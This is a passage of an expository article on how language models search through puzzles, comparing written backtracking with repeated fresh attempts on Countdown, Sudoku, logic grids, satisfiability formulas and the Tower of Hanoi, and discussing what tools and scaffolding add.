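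Reinforcement learning rewards reaching the goal and penalizes long routes, so it also trains the model to retreat, and the average number of steps falls to about W · K. With 3 branches, 10 pairs of points and 5 parallel edges, that is 30 steps instead of 29 million, leaving out constant factors. Wei and Kim also proved that a second model can learn efficient backtracking from the first model's written searches.

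Even here, the model occasionally backtracked by chance before reinforcement learning began, and training made it do so reliably. When a model succeeds too rarely to learn from rewards, as in Cai and colleagues' first attempt at Sudoku, it has to learn to backtrack from examples.

### Two ways to spend the same computation

Qin and colleagues asked whether backtracking, once learned, is worth the computation it uses. Their four-number Countdown games have 1,152 search paths, the same number as the puzzle of making 16, because the three steps offer 6, 3 and 1 possible pairs of numbers, with 4 operations for each pair. A fifth number would raise this to 46,080. Each path in the four-number game is only three steps long. A Sudoku solution is far longer, since the boards in this study had only about 20 of their 81 cells filled in.

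To produce training examples, the researchers ran a depth-first search program on 500,000 Countdown games. The program abandoned any state whose numbers had a sum too far from the target. This sometimes eliminated the solution, so the program solved only 57% of the games. For Sudoku, they used a program that combined depth-first guessing with seven techniques human players use, and it solved 98% of three million boards.

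The backtracking models were trained on complete records of these searches, while the direct-solution models were trained only on the correct path from each successful search. All the models were trained from scratch, and they had 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku.

When tested, a backtracking model wrote a single search of up to 4,096 tokens. A direct-solution model made n independent attempts, choosing tokens with some randomness, and got credit if any attempt was correct (best-of-n).

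The researchers compared the two at equal computation, which is not the same as equal length. Writing T tokens costs approximately

number of layers × (a · T + d · T(T + 1)/2)

where d is the number of values in a hidden state and a is the fixed amount of work per token in each layer. The last term is the cost of attending to earlier tokens. With the dimensions of the Countdown model, a search of 4,096 tokens costs as much as about 11 attempts of 512 tokens, although it is only 8 times as long.

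The direct-solution model did better than the backtracking model on 200 new Countdown games at every compute budget. On 200 new Sudoku boards, the backtracking model did better at every budget, though its lead shrank as the budget grew.

Best-of-n relied on a perfect checker to recognize a correct attempt, which is reasonable for these games because a few lines of code can check a sum or a completed board. When Qin and colleagues instead took the most common answer on Countdown, accuracy was about the same as for a single attempt. Voting works especially badly on Countdown because a game can have several correct solutions, which split the vote.

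### Why backtracking lost on Countdown

The backtracking model imitated the search program's weaknesses along with its method. It tended to make many mistakes on the games where the program also made many, and it solved 51% of the test games, close to the program's 57%. Increasing its size to 144 million parameters did not help. Qin and colleagues also trained a model on 32 search strategies, which improved accuracy, but it was still less accurate than the direct-solution model.

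The direct-solution model had no search to imitate. It needed fewer than ten attempts for most of the games it solved, and larger versions did better. On Sudoku, the program solved nearly every board, so imitating it limited the backtracking models less, and they still had room to improve as they grew.

The other cause was that the Countdown model wrote out work it could have done in a single pass. When two numbers remain, there are only four results to compare with the target, and a network can compute them in parallel. The researchers trained a new model on examples without the last search step. It solved 124 of the 200 games, up from 102, which was about as well as the direct-solution model did.

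Qin and colleagues counted 41 games that only the new model solved and 19 that only the old one solved, which contradicts their statement that the new model solved every game the old one had solved and more. The overall improvement is still clear, and it fits Ma and Sojoudi's proof that a model can look several steps ahead within each pass while it backtracks in writing.

### What reinforcement learning changed

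The researchers then trained both Countdown models further with GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. They used the same games as before, but the model no longer had to reproduce the program's searches.

The backtracking model improved at every level of computation. With its longest searches it solved nearly 70% of the test games, compared with 57% for the program and about the same as the direct-solution model before this training. Its mistakes also matched the program's less closely, which suggests that it had found other ways to search.

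Reinforcement learning made the direct-solution model much better at solving games in one attempt, raising its success rate to just over 40%. The model could already solve the same games within 64 attempts before this training, which made those solutions more reliable. But its attempts also became so similar that best-of-n, which depends on variety, no longer helped much.

The ranking on Countdown therefore depended partly on how the models were trained. An experiment on models with 17 million parameters is also weak evidence of exactly how a frontier model should balance backtracking against fresh attempts, since a frontier model can mix both in one chain of thought.

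### Where one long chain beats many short ones

On some problems, no practical number of fresh attempts is enough. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested a model on graphs made of two separate parts. The model gets a starting point and two possible destinations, and has to say which destination is in the same part as the start. Guessing is right half the time.

They proved that a transformer can always solve this with one chain of thought of length polynomial in the size of the graph. If it instead takes a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length, its accuracy falls toward 50% as the graphs grow. Running short chains in parallel and counting their votes adds only constant depth, so the procedure can still solve only problems in TC0. The proof assumes, as most theorists believe, that some problems solvable with about log n bits of working memory lie outside TC0.

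This leaves out chains of moderate length. To study them, Mirtaheri and colleagues imagined a searcher that can see only the neighbors of vertices it has already reached. It has to cross a row of d junctions, each joined to the next by a short route of l edges and a long one of 2l edges. The routes look the same at first, so the searcher will often take the long one.

The shortest path across has l · d edges, but a search limited to noticeably fewer than 1.5 · l · d steps does hardly better than guessing, because it would have to pick the short route unusually often, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially as d grows. A majority vote over such searches needs exponentially more attempts as d grows to make up for this, while a single search of slightly more than 2 · l · d steps almost always succeeds. Real transformers may use information from further ahead than this imagined searcher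 can, so the result is a guide to their behavior rather than a limit on it.

Mirtaheri and colleagues found this behavior in small, four-layer transformers trained on similar graphs with dead ends added. At the largest size, the model trained on complete depth-first searches reached the goal every time. A model trained on direct routes wrote a valid chain for 11% of problems, and one trained only on shortest routes never did.

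A searcher that picks at random from the unexplored directions has a 1 in 768 chance of following the shortest route on these graphs, so it would need about 530 independent attempts for an even chance of doing so at least once. Tests of repeated attempts on smaller graphs closely matched this kind of calculation.

Three open-weight reasoning models with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Their accuracy stayed near chance until they were allowed about 1,000 tokens, many of which they used to describe their approach. Voting over shorter chains hardly helped, but extra chains became useful once a single chain did better than chance.

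### When each method should win

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one correct solution, and twenty give 88%. Fresh attempts therefore work well when a solution is short, p is not too small, the attempts differ from one another, and a checker can reliably recognize a correct solution. Countdown meets all these conditions. The attempts can also run at the same time, so a user may not have to wait longer.

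Backtracking should work better than fresh attempts when a solution is long and much of a failed attempt is worth keeping. Suppose a problem requires ten choices in a row, each with a 50% chance of being right. Starting over after every failure takes an average of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts. A solver that notices each mistake at once and undoes only that choice makes about 20 choices in total.

Much of this saving depends on noticing mistakes early. If nothing reveals a wrong choice until the end, a solver that never repeats a combination still has to check about 512 of them on average. In Countdown, the numbers 18 and 11 look as promising as 18 and 2 until the solver tries to finish. In Sudoku, a wrong digit often produces a visible conflict long before the board is full.

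Qin and colleagues attribute the different results on the two games to the length of the solutions. They tested this with a longer version of Countdown, in which the first four of eight numbers must make the fifth, and the last four must then make the target. The direct-solution model's lead shrank, and at some budgets the backtracking model did better. But this version also lets a model check its work halfway, so the experiment doesn't separate the length of a solution from the chance to catch mistakes early.

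Shortening the Sudoku puzzles by filling in ten more cells reduced the backtracking model's lead at 38 million parameters, but the results at 17 million were unclear. The direct-solution model had supplied the extra digits, so the resulting boards may have suited it.

A model also has to use backtracking sensibly. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) describes spatial puzzles in which software let models undo their moves. Several weaker models backtracked heavily and improved. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B rarely backtracked. It finished more puzzles when it could undo moves, but its accuracy fell by 5.8%.

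For many problems, it is best to make several attempts, each long enough for the model to correct its mistakes. Several attempts are useful because one may go wrong early and never recover. Mirtaheri and colleagues' results suggest lengthening the chain first, because extra attempts add little while each one is no better than a guess.

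## Logic grids and satisfiability: how reliably written reasoning backtracks

Experiments with Countdown and Sudoku showed that small models can learn to backtrack when trained on a single game. Logic-grid puzzles, also known as zebra puzzles, can test how well general-purpose models backtrack. The solver gets a row of houses and a list of clues, and has to work out who lives in each house and what each person drinks, owns or does for fun.

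Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, built a test from 1,000 of these puzzles. In an easy one, Eric, Peter and Arnold live in three houses. One drinks milk, one water and one tea, and their hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening. There are six clues:

1. Arnold does not live in the first house.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer does not live in the first house.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
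5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker does not live in the second house.

The milk drinker has a neighbor on the left, so he can't be in the first house. He isn't in the second, which puts Eric in the third house and the cook in the second. Arnold is therefore in the second house, and Peter, who drinks tea, is in the first. The photographer isn't in the first house, so he is Eric, and Peter is the gardener. Each step follows from the ones before it, so the solver never has to guess.

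### Grading the puzzles

A puzzle with N houses and M attributes, such as name, drink and hobby, has

(N!)^M

possible arrangements. For the example, this is 6³ = 216. The largest puzzles in the test have six houses and six attributes, which gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

A puzzle with many possible arrangements may require little backtracking, since good clues can rule out nearly all of them at once. Lin and colleagues therefore also ran Z3, a widely used solver, 32 times on each puzzle and recorded the average number of conflicts, which are points where the solver reaches a contradiction and has to go back. A puzzle with no conflicts can usually be solved by straightforward deduction, as the example can.

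The table shows the share of puzzles that each model solved, grouped by number of arrangements. A model had to fill in every cell correctly to get credit.

| Model | All puzzles | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 81.0% | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7% | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| o1-preview | 71.4% | 98.1% | 88.2% | 59.5% | 17.0% |
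| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32.6% | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

The top three models had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. The others also wrote out steps before answering, but far fewer. GPT-4o averaged 544 tokens of reasoning per puzzle, compared with 5,346 for o1-preview. Lin and colleagues ran o1 three times and took the best result, which slightly favors it but can't explain such a large gap in scores.

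On puzzles where Z3 encountered fewer than 20 conflicts, o1-preview wrote about 400 tokens per conflict. Above 30 conflicts, its reasoning stopped getting longer. It also tended to write more on puzzles it got wrong than on those it got right, so it did not fail simply because it answered too soon.

### Why more attempts helped so little

Lin and colleagues also sampled 128 answers from GPT-4o for each puzzle and counted the puzzle as solved if any was right. This assumes a perfect checker, as in the Countdown tests. GPT-4o's overall score rose from 31.7% to 69.1%, nearly as high as o1-preview's, but on the hardest puzzles it rose only from 0.5% to 7.0%.

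If GPT-4o had a 0.5% chance of success on each attempt at each of those puzzles, it would have solved about 47% of them within 128 attempts. Its chance must have been far lower on most of them. The 128 attempts used roughly 70,000 tokens per puzzle, about 13 times as many as o1-preview, which solved 17% of the hardest group.

Without a perfect checker, the extra attempts helped much less. Choosing an answer by majority vote over 32 attempts gave 38.0%, and having another model score the answers gave 33.9%.

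Asking GPT-4o to look for mistakes in its answer and correct them raised its score to 33.0%, and asking again lowered it to 32.1%. Even telling it which answers were wrong brought the score to only 34.8%. GPT-4o could try again when asked, but it rarely found and repaired the step that had gone wrong.

### Scores in 2026

By 2026, the original puzzles had become much easier for the best models. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, still led the test's official leaderboard in June 2026 with 91.7%. That leaderboard seems to have been incomplete, since LLM Stats' *ZebraLogic* page, which collects results from several developers, lists 97.3% for a Qwen3 reasoning model.

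Models without a separate reasoning mode have improved even more. The best such model in the original study scored 36.2%. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives 89.3% for a chat model from the Chinese company Meituan, and LLM Stats lists 95.0% for a Qwen3 model of the same kind. These newer models can still write out a long solution in their answers, so their scores do not show that they solve the puzzles in a single pass.

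These results predate the frontier models of late 2026, which could probably solve most of the 1,000 puzzles easily. Grid size still matters, though. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that larger grids led several reasoning models to write more and solve fewer puzzles.

Skaisgiris and colleagues made 400 harder puzzles with up to eight houses and ten attributes, the largest of which allow about 10⁴⁶ arrangements. They gave OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b up to 30,720 tokens for each puzzle, and it used them all every time without producing a solution. The model therefore needed more than 30,720 tokens for these puzzles, but the test doesn't show how many it would have solved with a higher limit.

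The same model did far better when it only had to translate the clues into a formal description and a conventional solver did the searching, getting 84.75% of the harder puzzles right. With the same solver, Devstral Small 2, a 24-billion-parameter model, got 97.9% on the original test.

### One conflict and one retry

It is hard to tell which part of a search goes wrong in a logic grid, because a model has to understand the clues, draw conclusions from them and decide when to backtrack. Satisfiability (SAT) is a simpler setting. The task is to make each variable in a formula true or false so that every clause holds. A clause is a list of conditions joined by "or", so it holds if at least one of them does.

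Phua and colleagues illustrate the search with a formula that has three variables (here x, y and z) and four clauses:

1. x or y or z
2. not x or not y
3. not x or y or not z
4. x or not y or not z

| Step | Choice | What follows | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x is true | Clause 2 holds only if y is false | Continue |
| 2 | z is true | None of the conditions in clause 3 holds | Backtrack |
| 3 | z is false | All four clauses hold | Stop |

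Backtracking undoes only the choice of z and leaves x true and y false. A careful solver would not have set z to true, because after the first step clause 3 can hold only if z is false. The example includes this mistake to show what a conflict looks like.

At each step of a search, the right decision depends only on the current state, which consists of the values assigned so far, what follows from them, and which options the search has already tried. Phua and colleagues found that transformers trained on written records of searches often fail to base their decisions on the current state alone, for two separate reasons.

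### Facts scattered through the record

The information a model needs may be in the text but spread over too many places. Phua and colleagues studied this with trees in which a root has k children and the model has to visit them all. Before it can tell that it has finished, it must check that every child appears somewhere in the record. If it retrieves each of these k facts correctly with probability r, and its errors are independent, it gets all of them right with probability

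r^k

If r is 98%, the model would get everything right 92% of the time with four children, 52% with 32 and 8% with 128. In the experiments, accuracy fell along a curve of this shape but departed from the prediction at 128 children, probably because the errors were no longer independent.

Breadth-first search did not have this problem because its record contains a queue of vertices to visit, and the model can find the next one in the most recent entry. Depth-first search became just as easy to learn when the researchers rewrote the record so that each step listed the children already visited.

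### Decisions that depend on the route

Restating the current state did not stop models from relying on earlier steps. In the records of a search program, earlier steps often help predict the next one. For example, if the program tends to backtrack several times in a row, a model can learn to backtrack whenever it has just done so, without checking for a contradiction. This habit works on similar records but fails when the same state comes up after a different series of steps.

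Phua and colleagues measured how much the earlier steps of a search affected a model's choice of next action. They trained a small transformer on the records of 5,000 searches, on formulas with 50 variables and about 200 clauses. They then collected 28,420 pairs of moments at which the current state was identical but the earlier steps differed. The model preferred the same next action in only 71% of pairs.

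They fixed this by hiding the earlier steps from the model. They changed the attention so that each step could use the formula and its own description of the current state, but no previous step. They also restarted the position numbering at every step, so that it did not depend on how long the search had been running. With these changes, the model's decisions were the same in every pair, as the design guarantees.

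Hiding the earlier steps removes no information required for the search, because the description of the current state already includes the options tried so far. A model that writes ordinary text may not have such a description, in which case hiding its earlier steps would remove its record of which attempts had failed.

The researchers tested the models in two ways. One kept the full record of the search in the text, as a chain of thought does. The other removed it before each step and left only the formula and the current state. The table shows the share of new formulas that each model solved:

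| Model | Full record kept | Earlier steps removed |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with ordinary attention | 16.5% | 4.8% |
| Transformer with earlier steps hidden | 28.9% | 93.4% |
| Ordinary transformer trained on 100,000 separate states | – | 93.0% |
| Simple network given the state of each variable | – | 99.2% |

The ordinary transformer had learned to depend on the record, so it did even worse without it. Hiding the earlier steps worked well only when the researchers also removed them from the text. Otherwise, the text grew longer than any the model had seen in training, and the model's accuracy fell even though it could not read the hidden steps.

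An ordinary transformer did just as well without special attention when it learned from separate states. Hiding earlier steps lets developers keep using the complete records that search programs already produce. But the state has to be spelled out too, since the model solved less than 5% of the formulas when the researchers hid the earlier steps without restating what was known about each variable.

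### What the model did not have to do

The 93% success rate overstates the model's own ability, because outside software worked out the consequences of each choice, marked contradictions, tracked which options had been tried and restored earlier states. The model, which had about 6 million parameters, only had to choose a variable and a value or signal when to backtrack. Without the software, none of the models solved more than a negligible share of the formulas.

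The formulas were also easy. A program that used the same software, made its choices at random and backtracked only when it reached a contradiction solved every one of them. Phua and colleagues present the experiment as a way to diagnose transformers, and it works well for that because the difficulty of the search is unlikely to explain a failure on such an easy decision.

Noticing a dead end before it produces a visible contradiction is much harder. The researchers tried to teach the model to do this and found no benefit. Going back too early is risky as well. If a model wrongly abandons a good state with probability a, and the only route to a solution passes through M choices, its chance of staying on that route is

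(1 − a)^M

With an error rate of 1% and 50 choices, this is about 61%.

Phua and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that existing language models might benefit from clearing their context at each step and restarting from a written summary of the current state. A language model also begins with far more training than their small transformer had, so it may depend less on how it reached a state. Their results are a reason to look for the same failures in large models, but they do not show how common those failures are.

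### Ruling out every option

A solver can stop as soon as it finds values that satisfy a formula, but to show that none exist, it has to rule out every possibility, which usually means trying many branches and backing out of all of them. Unsatisfiable formulas are therefore a demanding test of backtracking, as long as the model can't succeed by guessing.

Guessing is a serious problem in tests that use random formulas. When each clause has three conditions, nearly all large random formulas are satisfiable if they have well under 4.26 clauses per variable and unsatisfiable if they have well over that. A model that always answers "satisfiable" will therefore score very well on formulas far below that ratio. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, found a strong bias of this kind in most of the 12 models they tested.

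To correct for it, they built pairs of nearly identical formulas by taking an unsatisfiable formula and making a small change that allowed a solution, such as deleting a clause or reversing one condition. A model got credit only if it classified both formulas correctly. Random guessing would score 25%, and always answering "satisfiable" would score zero.

OpenAI's GPT-5 got both formulas right in 79% of pairs with 25 variables. With 50 variables it got 35% of pairs right, but only about a fifth of the runs finished before timing out, so that figure is a rough estimate at best. Models without trained reasoning typically scored below 20% at 25 variables or more, worse than flipping a coin for each formula, because they so often called both satisfiable.

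How a problem is expressed also affects performance. Zhang and colleagues converted the same formulas into questions about whether a small set of vertices in a graph can touch every edge. The conversion preserves the answer, but GPT-5's score on the 25-variable pairs fell from 79% to about 27%. The graph version is larger, so some of the drop may come from the extra text.

Other studies have found the same bias. In *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), Llama 3 70B wrongly judged 80% of unsatisfiable formulas to be satisfiable. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) guards against lucky guesses by also requiring models to supply values that satisfy the formula. This works well for satisfiable formulas, but there is no comparably short evidence a model could give that a formula is unsatisfiable.

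These tests did not include the strongest models of late 2026, and results varied widely even among earlier ones. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) graded satisfiability problems by difficulty. Most models began to fail at level 3, while GPT-5 Pro solved everything up to level 6.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to report how many times they had backtracked. A conventional solver makes the most decisions on formulas with about 4.26 clauses per variable, but the models' reported numbers showed no such peak. This is weak evidence about how the models searched, because a model can miscount its own steps or make up a number. The prompt also told models to give only their final results, so those without a reasoning mode may have written down little of their search.

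### Are problems that are hard for solvers hard for models?

ZebraLogic's second measure of difficulty is based on the assumption that puzzles with many solver conflicts are also hard for language models. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) tested this assumption on formulas that look similar but differ greatly in how hard they are for a solver.

The formulas come from a puzzle about graphs. Every edge is either on or off, and a rule at each vertex sets whether an odd or even number of its edges must be on. Adding up these numbers over all the vertices counts each edge that is on twice, so the total must be even. But if an odd number of vertices have the "odd" rule, the total would have to be odd, so the puzzle has no solution.

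A solver that does not use this argument has to find the contradiction by combining clauses. This is fairly easy when the graph is shaped like a ladder, but takes exponentially many steps when its vertices are densely interconnected in a certain way. On formulas with about 60 variables, the solver Glucose typically hit 117 conflicts for ladders and 5,550 for the interconnected graphs, although both kinds of formula had nearly the same number of clauses per variable.

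Verma gave smaller versions, with 12 to 30 variables, to three language models, along with random formulas for comparison. The second column shows the median number of conflicts for Glucose at about 24 variables, and the others show how often each model gave the right verdict:

| Formulas | Solver conflicts | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder, unsatisfiable | 33 | 38% | 22% | 47% |
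| Interconnected, unsatisfiable | 113 | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Random, unsatisfiable | 11 | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Random, satisfiable | 2.5 | 92% | 100% | 38% |

Like the solver, two models did better on the ladders, but Llama 4 did much better on the interconnected graphs. All three models did badly on random unsatisfiable formulas, which were the easiest unsatisfiable formulas for the solver. Mistral Large 3 scored low on satisfiable formulas partly because it gave no usable verdict on 58% of them.

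Reasoning length did not follow solver difficulty either. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a reasoning model, typically used 9,998 on ladders and 8,385 on interconnected graphs. With larger formulas and twice the limit, it used slightly more on the interconnected graphs, but the difference could easily be due to chance. On the random unsatisfiable formulas, it hit the limit of about 16,000 tokens in every run that gave a verdict.

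The way a formula is written can matter more than its logic. Verma also tested formulas stating that n + 1 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only n holes, which is impossible. Llama 3.3 correctly judged all five of these formulas unsatisfiable in their usual form. When Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, which doesn't change the logic, its accuracy fell to about 7%. Llama 4 did badly on nearly all versions, so familiarity with the standard form does not explain the results in general.

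The study has two important limits. At the sizes the models received, the interconnected graphs caused only three or four times as many conflicts as the ladders, a much smaller gap than at 60 variables. The main comparison also relied on yes-or-no verdicts from models without trained reasoning, and these models may not have searched much.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that these graph formulas are hard for both solvers and language models, because the contradiction appears only when all the rules are combined. This is compatible with Verma's results, since the formulas may be hard for models in general even if the shape of the graph, which strongly affects how hard they are for a solver, makes no consistent difference for models.

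Verma's results disagree more directly with ZebraLogic. Lin and colleagues found that accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer as solver conflicts increased, while Verma found neither pattern among formulas of similar size. Size may explain much of the difference. Larger logic grids tend to produce more conflicts, but they also have more cells to fill and more clues to track, and either could make a model fail. But ZebraLogic's strongest evidence comes from reasoning models that had to complete a whole grid, which tests search better than a yes-or-no question does. Giving such models grids of the same size with different numbers of conflicts would help separate the effect of conflicts from that of size.

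Even then, the number of conflicts would depend on the search method. Z3 learns a new rule from each contradiction, which keeps it from repeating the same mistake elsewhere. A simpler program would have to backtrack more often on the same puzzle, while someone who notices that the total in the graph puzzle must be even does not have to backtrack at all. o1-preview wrote 400 tokens for each of Z3's conflicts, so it worked longer on harder puzzles, but it may not have backtracked in the same places or the same number of times.

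## Tower of Hanoi and research tasks: what tools and repeated runs add

Logic grids require a model to search while keeping an exact record, but the Tower of Hanoi requires only the record. The puzzle has three pegs, with disks stacked on the first in order of size, the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

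To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk across, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then

M(n) = 2 · M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi takes 7 moves with three disks and 1,023 with ten. The smallest disk moves on every other turn, always to the next peg in the same direction around the three. On the turns in between, only one legal move leaves the smallest disk in place. The solution is therefore a long series of exact steps that requires no guessing or backtracking. Even so, the puzzle became the center of a dispute over whether reasoning models can reason.

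### Apple's experiment

The dispute began in June 2025 with an Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, with 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and solutions longer than the minimum still counted as correct.

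With five disks, which take 31 moves, Claude was almost always right. Models began to fail at around eight disks, or 255 moves, and accuracy soon fell to zero. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although most were far from the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a sign of a basic limit on how well written reasoning scales.

The researchers then put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, which surprised the researchers because finding a method should take more work than following one. But the method appears in many textbooks and programming courses, so the models probably knew it already. The result suggests that the models failed at carrying out the method, and it is little evidence about whether they can search.

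### Three objections

Critics objected that solutions to the largest puzzles could not fit within the token limit. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, a 13-disk solution takes roughly 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. A 12-disk solution takes about 41,000, which leaves too little room to write the moves once while reasoning and again in the answer. But an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600, so the token limit can't explain why models began to fail there. It also can't explain why, with ten disks, Claude often made its first mistake around move 100.

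*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also points out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles have no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. Apple used a three-person boat for the larger groups, but that boat cannot get six or more pairs across, so marking a model wrong on those versions shows nothing about its reasoning.

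However, Claude also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings. Its river-crossing plans typically broke a rule after about four moves. This failure is more relevant to backtracking than the Hanoi results are, because the solver has to choose among boatloads, many of which are unsafe or lead nowhere. Shojaee and colleagues suggest another possible cause, that large river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web and the models may have seen few of them in training.

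The third objection is that models do much better when they can write a program. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a test in which models were asked to write a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy", using fewer than 5,000 tokens.

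This was a preliminary test without exact success rates, and it changed the task. A Hanoi program needs only the three-part method described above, which the models could have recalled, and the computer then makes all 32,767 moves. The test shows that the models knew how to solve the puzzle, but not that they could have carried out the solution themselves. Outside an experiment, there is rarely a reason to make them do so.

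### How small errors add up

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* explains the collapse by the compounding of independent errors, as in the satisfiability searches: a model that gets each move right with probability p completes L moves without a mistake with probability p^L. The table shows the result for two levels of accuracy:

| Disks | Moves | 99.9% accuracy per move | 99.99% accuracy per move |
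|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Almost zero | 4% |

A model can therefore seem to collapse as disks are added without losing any ability, because each extra disk doubles the number of chances to make a mistake. Cutting its error rate per move to a tenth would let it handle about three more disks.

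The formula fits Apple's results only loosely. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake with 10 disks, but fewer than 50 with 12. If p were the same for every puzzle, the first mistake would come at about the same point in both, so larger puzzles must also have made individual moves less reliable.

The formula also assumes that a single mistake is fatal. Suppose that a checker examines each move and catches a share d of the errors, and the model then undoes the move and tries again. The chance that a move ends up correct is

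p / (1 − (1 − p) · d)

If a model makes each move with 99.9% accuracy, a checker that catches half the errors raises its chance of completing a 1,023-move solution from 36% to 60%. Catching 90% of the errors raises the chance to 90%, and catching 99% raises it to 99%. If the checker catches every error, the model always finishes, and it needs an average of about one extra try in the whole solution.

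Mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi are especially easy to find and correct. A few lines of code can catch every illegal move. A legal move in the wrong direction makes the solution longer, but the player can still reach the goal from any legal position in at most 2ⁿ − 1 moves, where n is the number of disks. Both Apple's study and *Empirical Evidence* counted a solution as failed if it contained even one illegal move, and gave the model no chance to correct it. That is a fair test of exact execution, but a poor guide to how well a model can do when software reports its mistakes.

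A model can also check its own moves in writing, but this helps less if it tends to repeat the mistake when it rereads them. GPT-4o, for example, rarely managed to fix its own logic grids.

### The same puzzles in 2026

*Empirical Evidence*, from April 2026, covers six reasoning models and nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. All six models solved the Tower of Hanoi at levels 1 and 2, but the weaker ones began to fail at level 3. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at level 4.

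GPT-5 Pro was therefore among the models that failed at level 4, even though it solved about 80% of all puzzles, the best overall record. It got further than any other model on satisfiability, which requires search, but did worse than DeepSeek V3.2 on a puzzle that requires none. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the Rubik's Cube at level 6, but it failed early on several other puzzles. Results this uneven are hard to explain by a single limit on reasoning.

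The study shares a weakness with Apple's. It counts an answer as a "collapse" if the model does not produce a complete, readable solution within its token budget, and the budget stayed the same as the puzzles got larger. Some of the collapses may therefore have happened because the model ran out of tokens. The study also included no models from the second half of 2026, and stronger ones have since appeared.

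### What tools supply

A tool can be a calculator, a programming language, a solver or a store of files. The software that connects a model to its tools, saves its work and starts new attempts is known as scaffolding, and a model that works this way over many steps is an agent. Tools can supply everything that the solver of the number puzzle needed:

| What a search needs | In written reasoning | With tools |
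|---|---|---|
| The current state | The model restates it or pieces it together from earlier text | A program stores it exactly |
| A test | The model judges its own work | A program or solver runs the check |
| A way to undo a choice | The model writes out the earlier state again | Software restores a saved copy |
| A record of failures | Failed attempts fill up the context | A file keeps them outside the context |
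| A stopping rule | The model decides when to answer | A loop runs until a test succeeds or the budget runs out |

A program can also use brute force instead of clever search. It can try all 1,152 sequences for making 16 from 96, 11, 78 and 22 in a fraction of a second, without arithmetic mistakes. This works only when there are few enough options. A program that checks a million combinations per second would need almost 13 days to try every combination of 40 yes-or-no choices, and each extra choice would double the time.

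The check has to be independent of the model's mistakes. If a model misreads a rule and then writes a test based on the same misreading, its wrong answer will pass. A solver has the same weakness, since it solves whatever problem the model describes.

### The same model in two setups

The best way to measure what tools add is to give the same model the same problems with and without them. The harder logic grids come close to this comparison, since gpt-oss-20b solved none in writing but most with a solver. The token limit could explain part of that gap, but the result is still strong evidence that the model understood most of the puzzles and failed at the search.

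Scaffolding can greatly affect even a frontier model's performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. EconoTimes (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own system. OpenAI highlighted the higher score.

The model was the same in both runs, so the 37-point difference must come from the setup. But setups can differ in how they present the game, what information they carry over between turns and what software the model can run, so the two scores don't show how much of the difference comes from any one tool. Because the setup can change a score this much, it is also risky to compare two models' scores unless both used the same one.

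### When another try repeats the mistake

Repeated runs help only if a model's attempts differ and something can pick out the right one. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested both how much attempts vary and whether longer reasoning helps. Their 544 questions, written in groups of four close variants, are meant to be easy for people. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. They asked 18 models each question six times, without tools.

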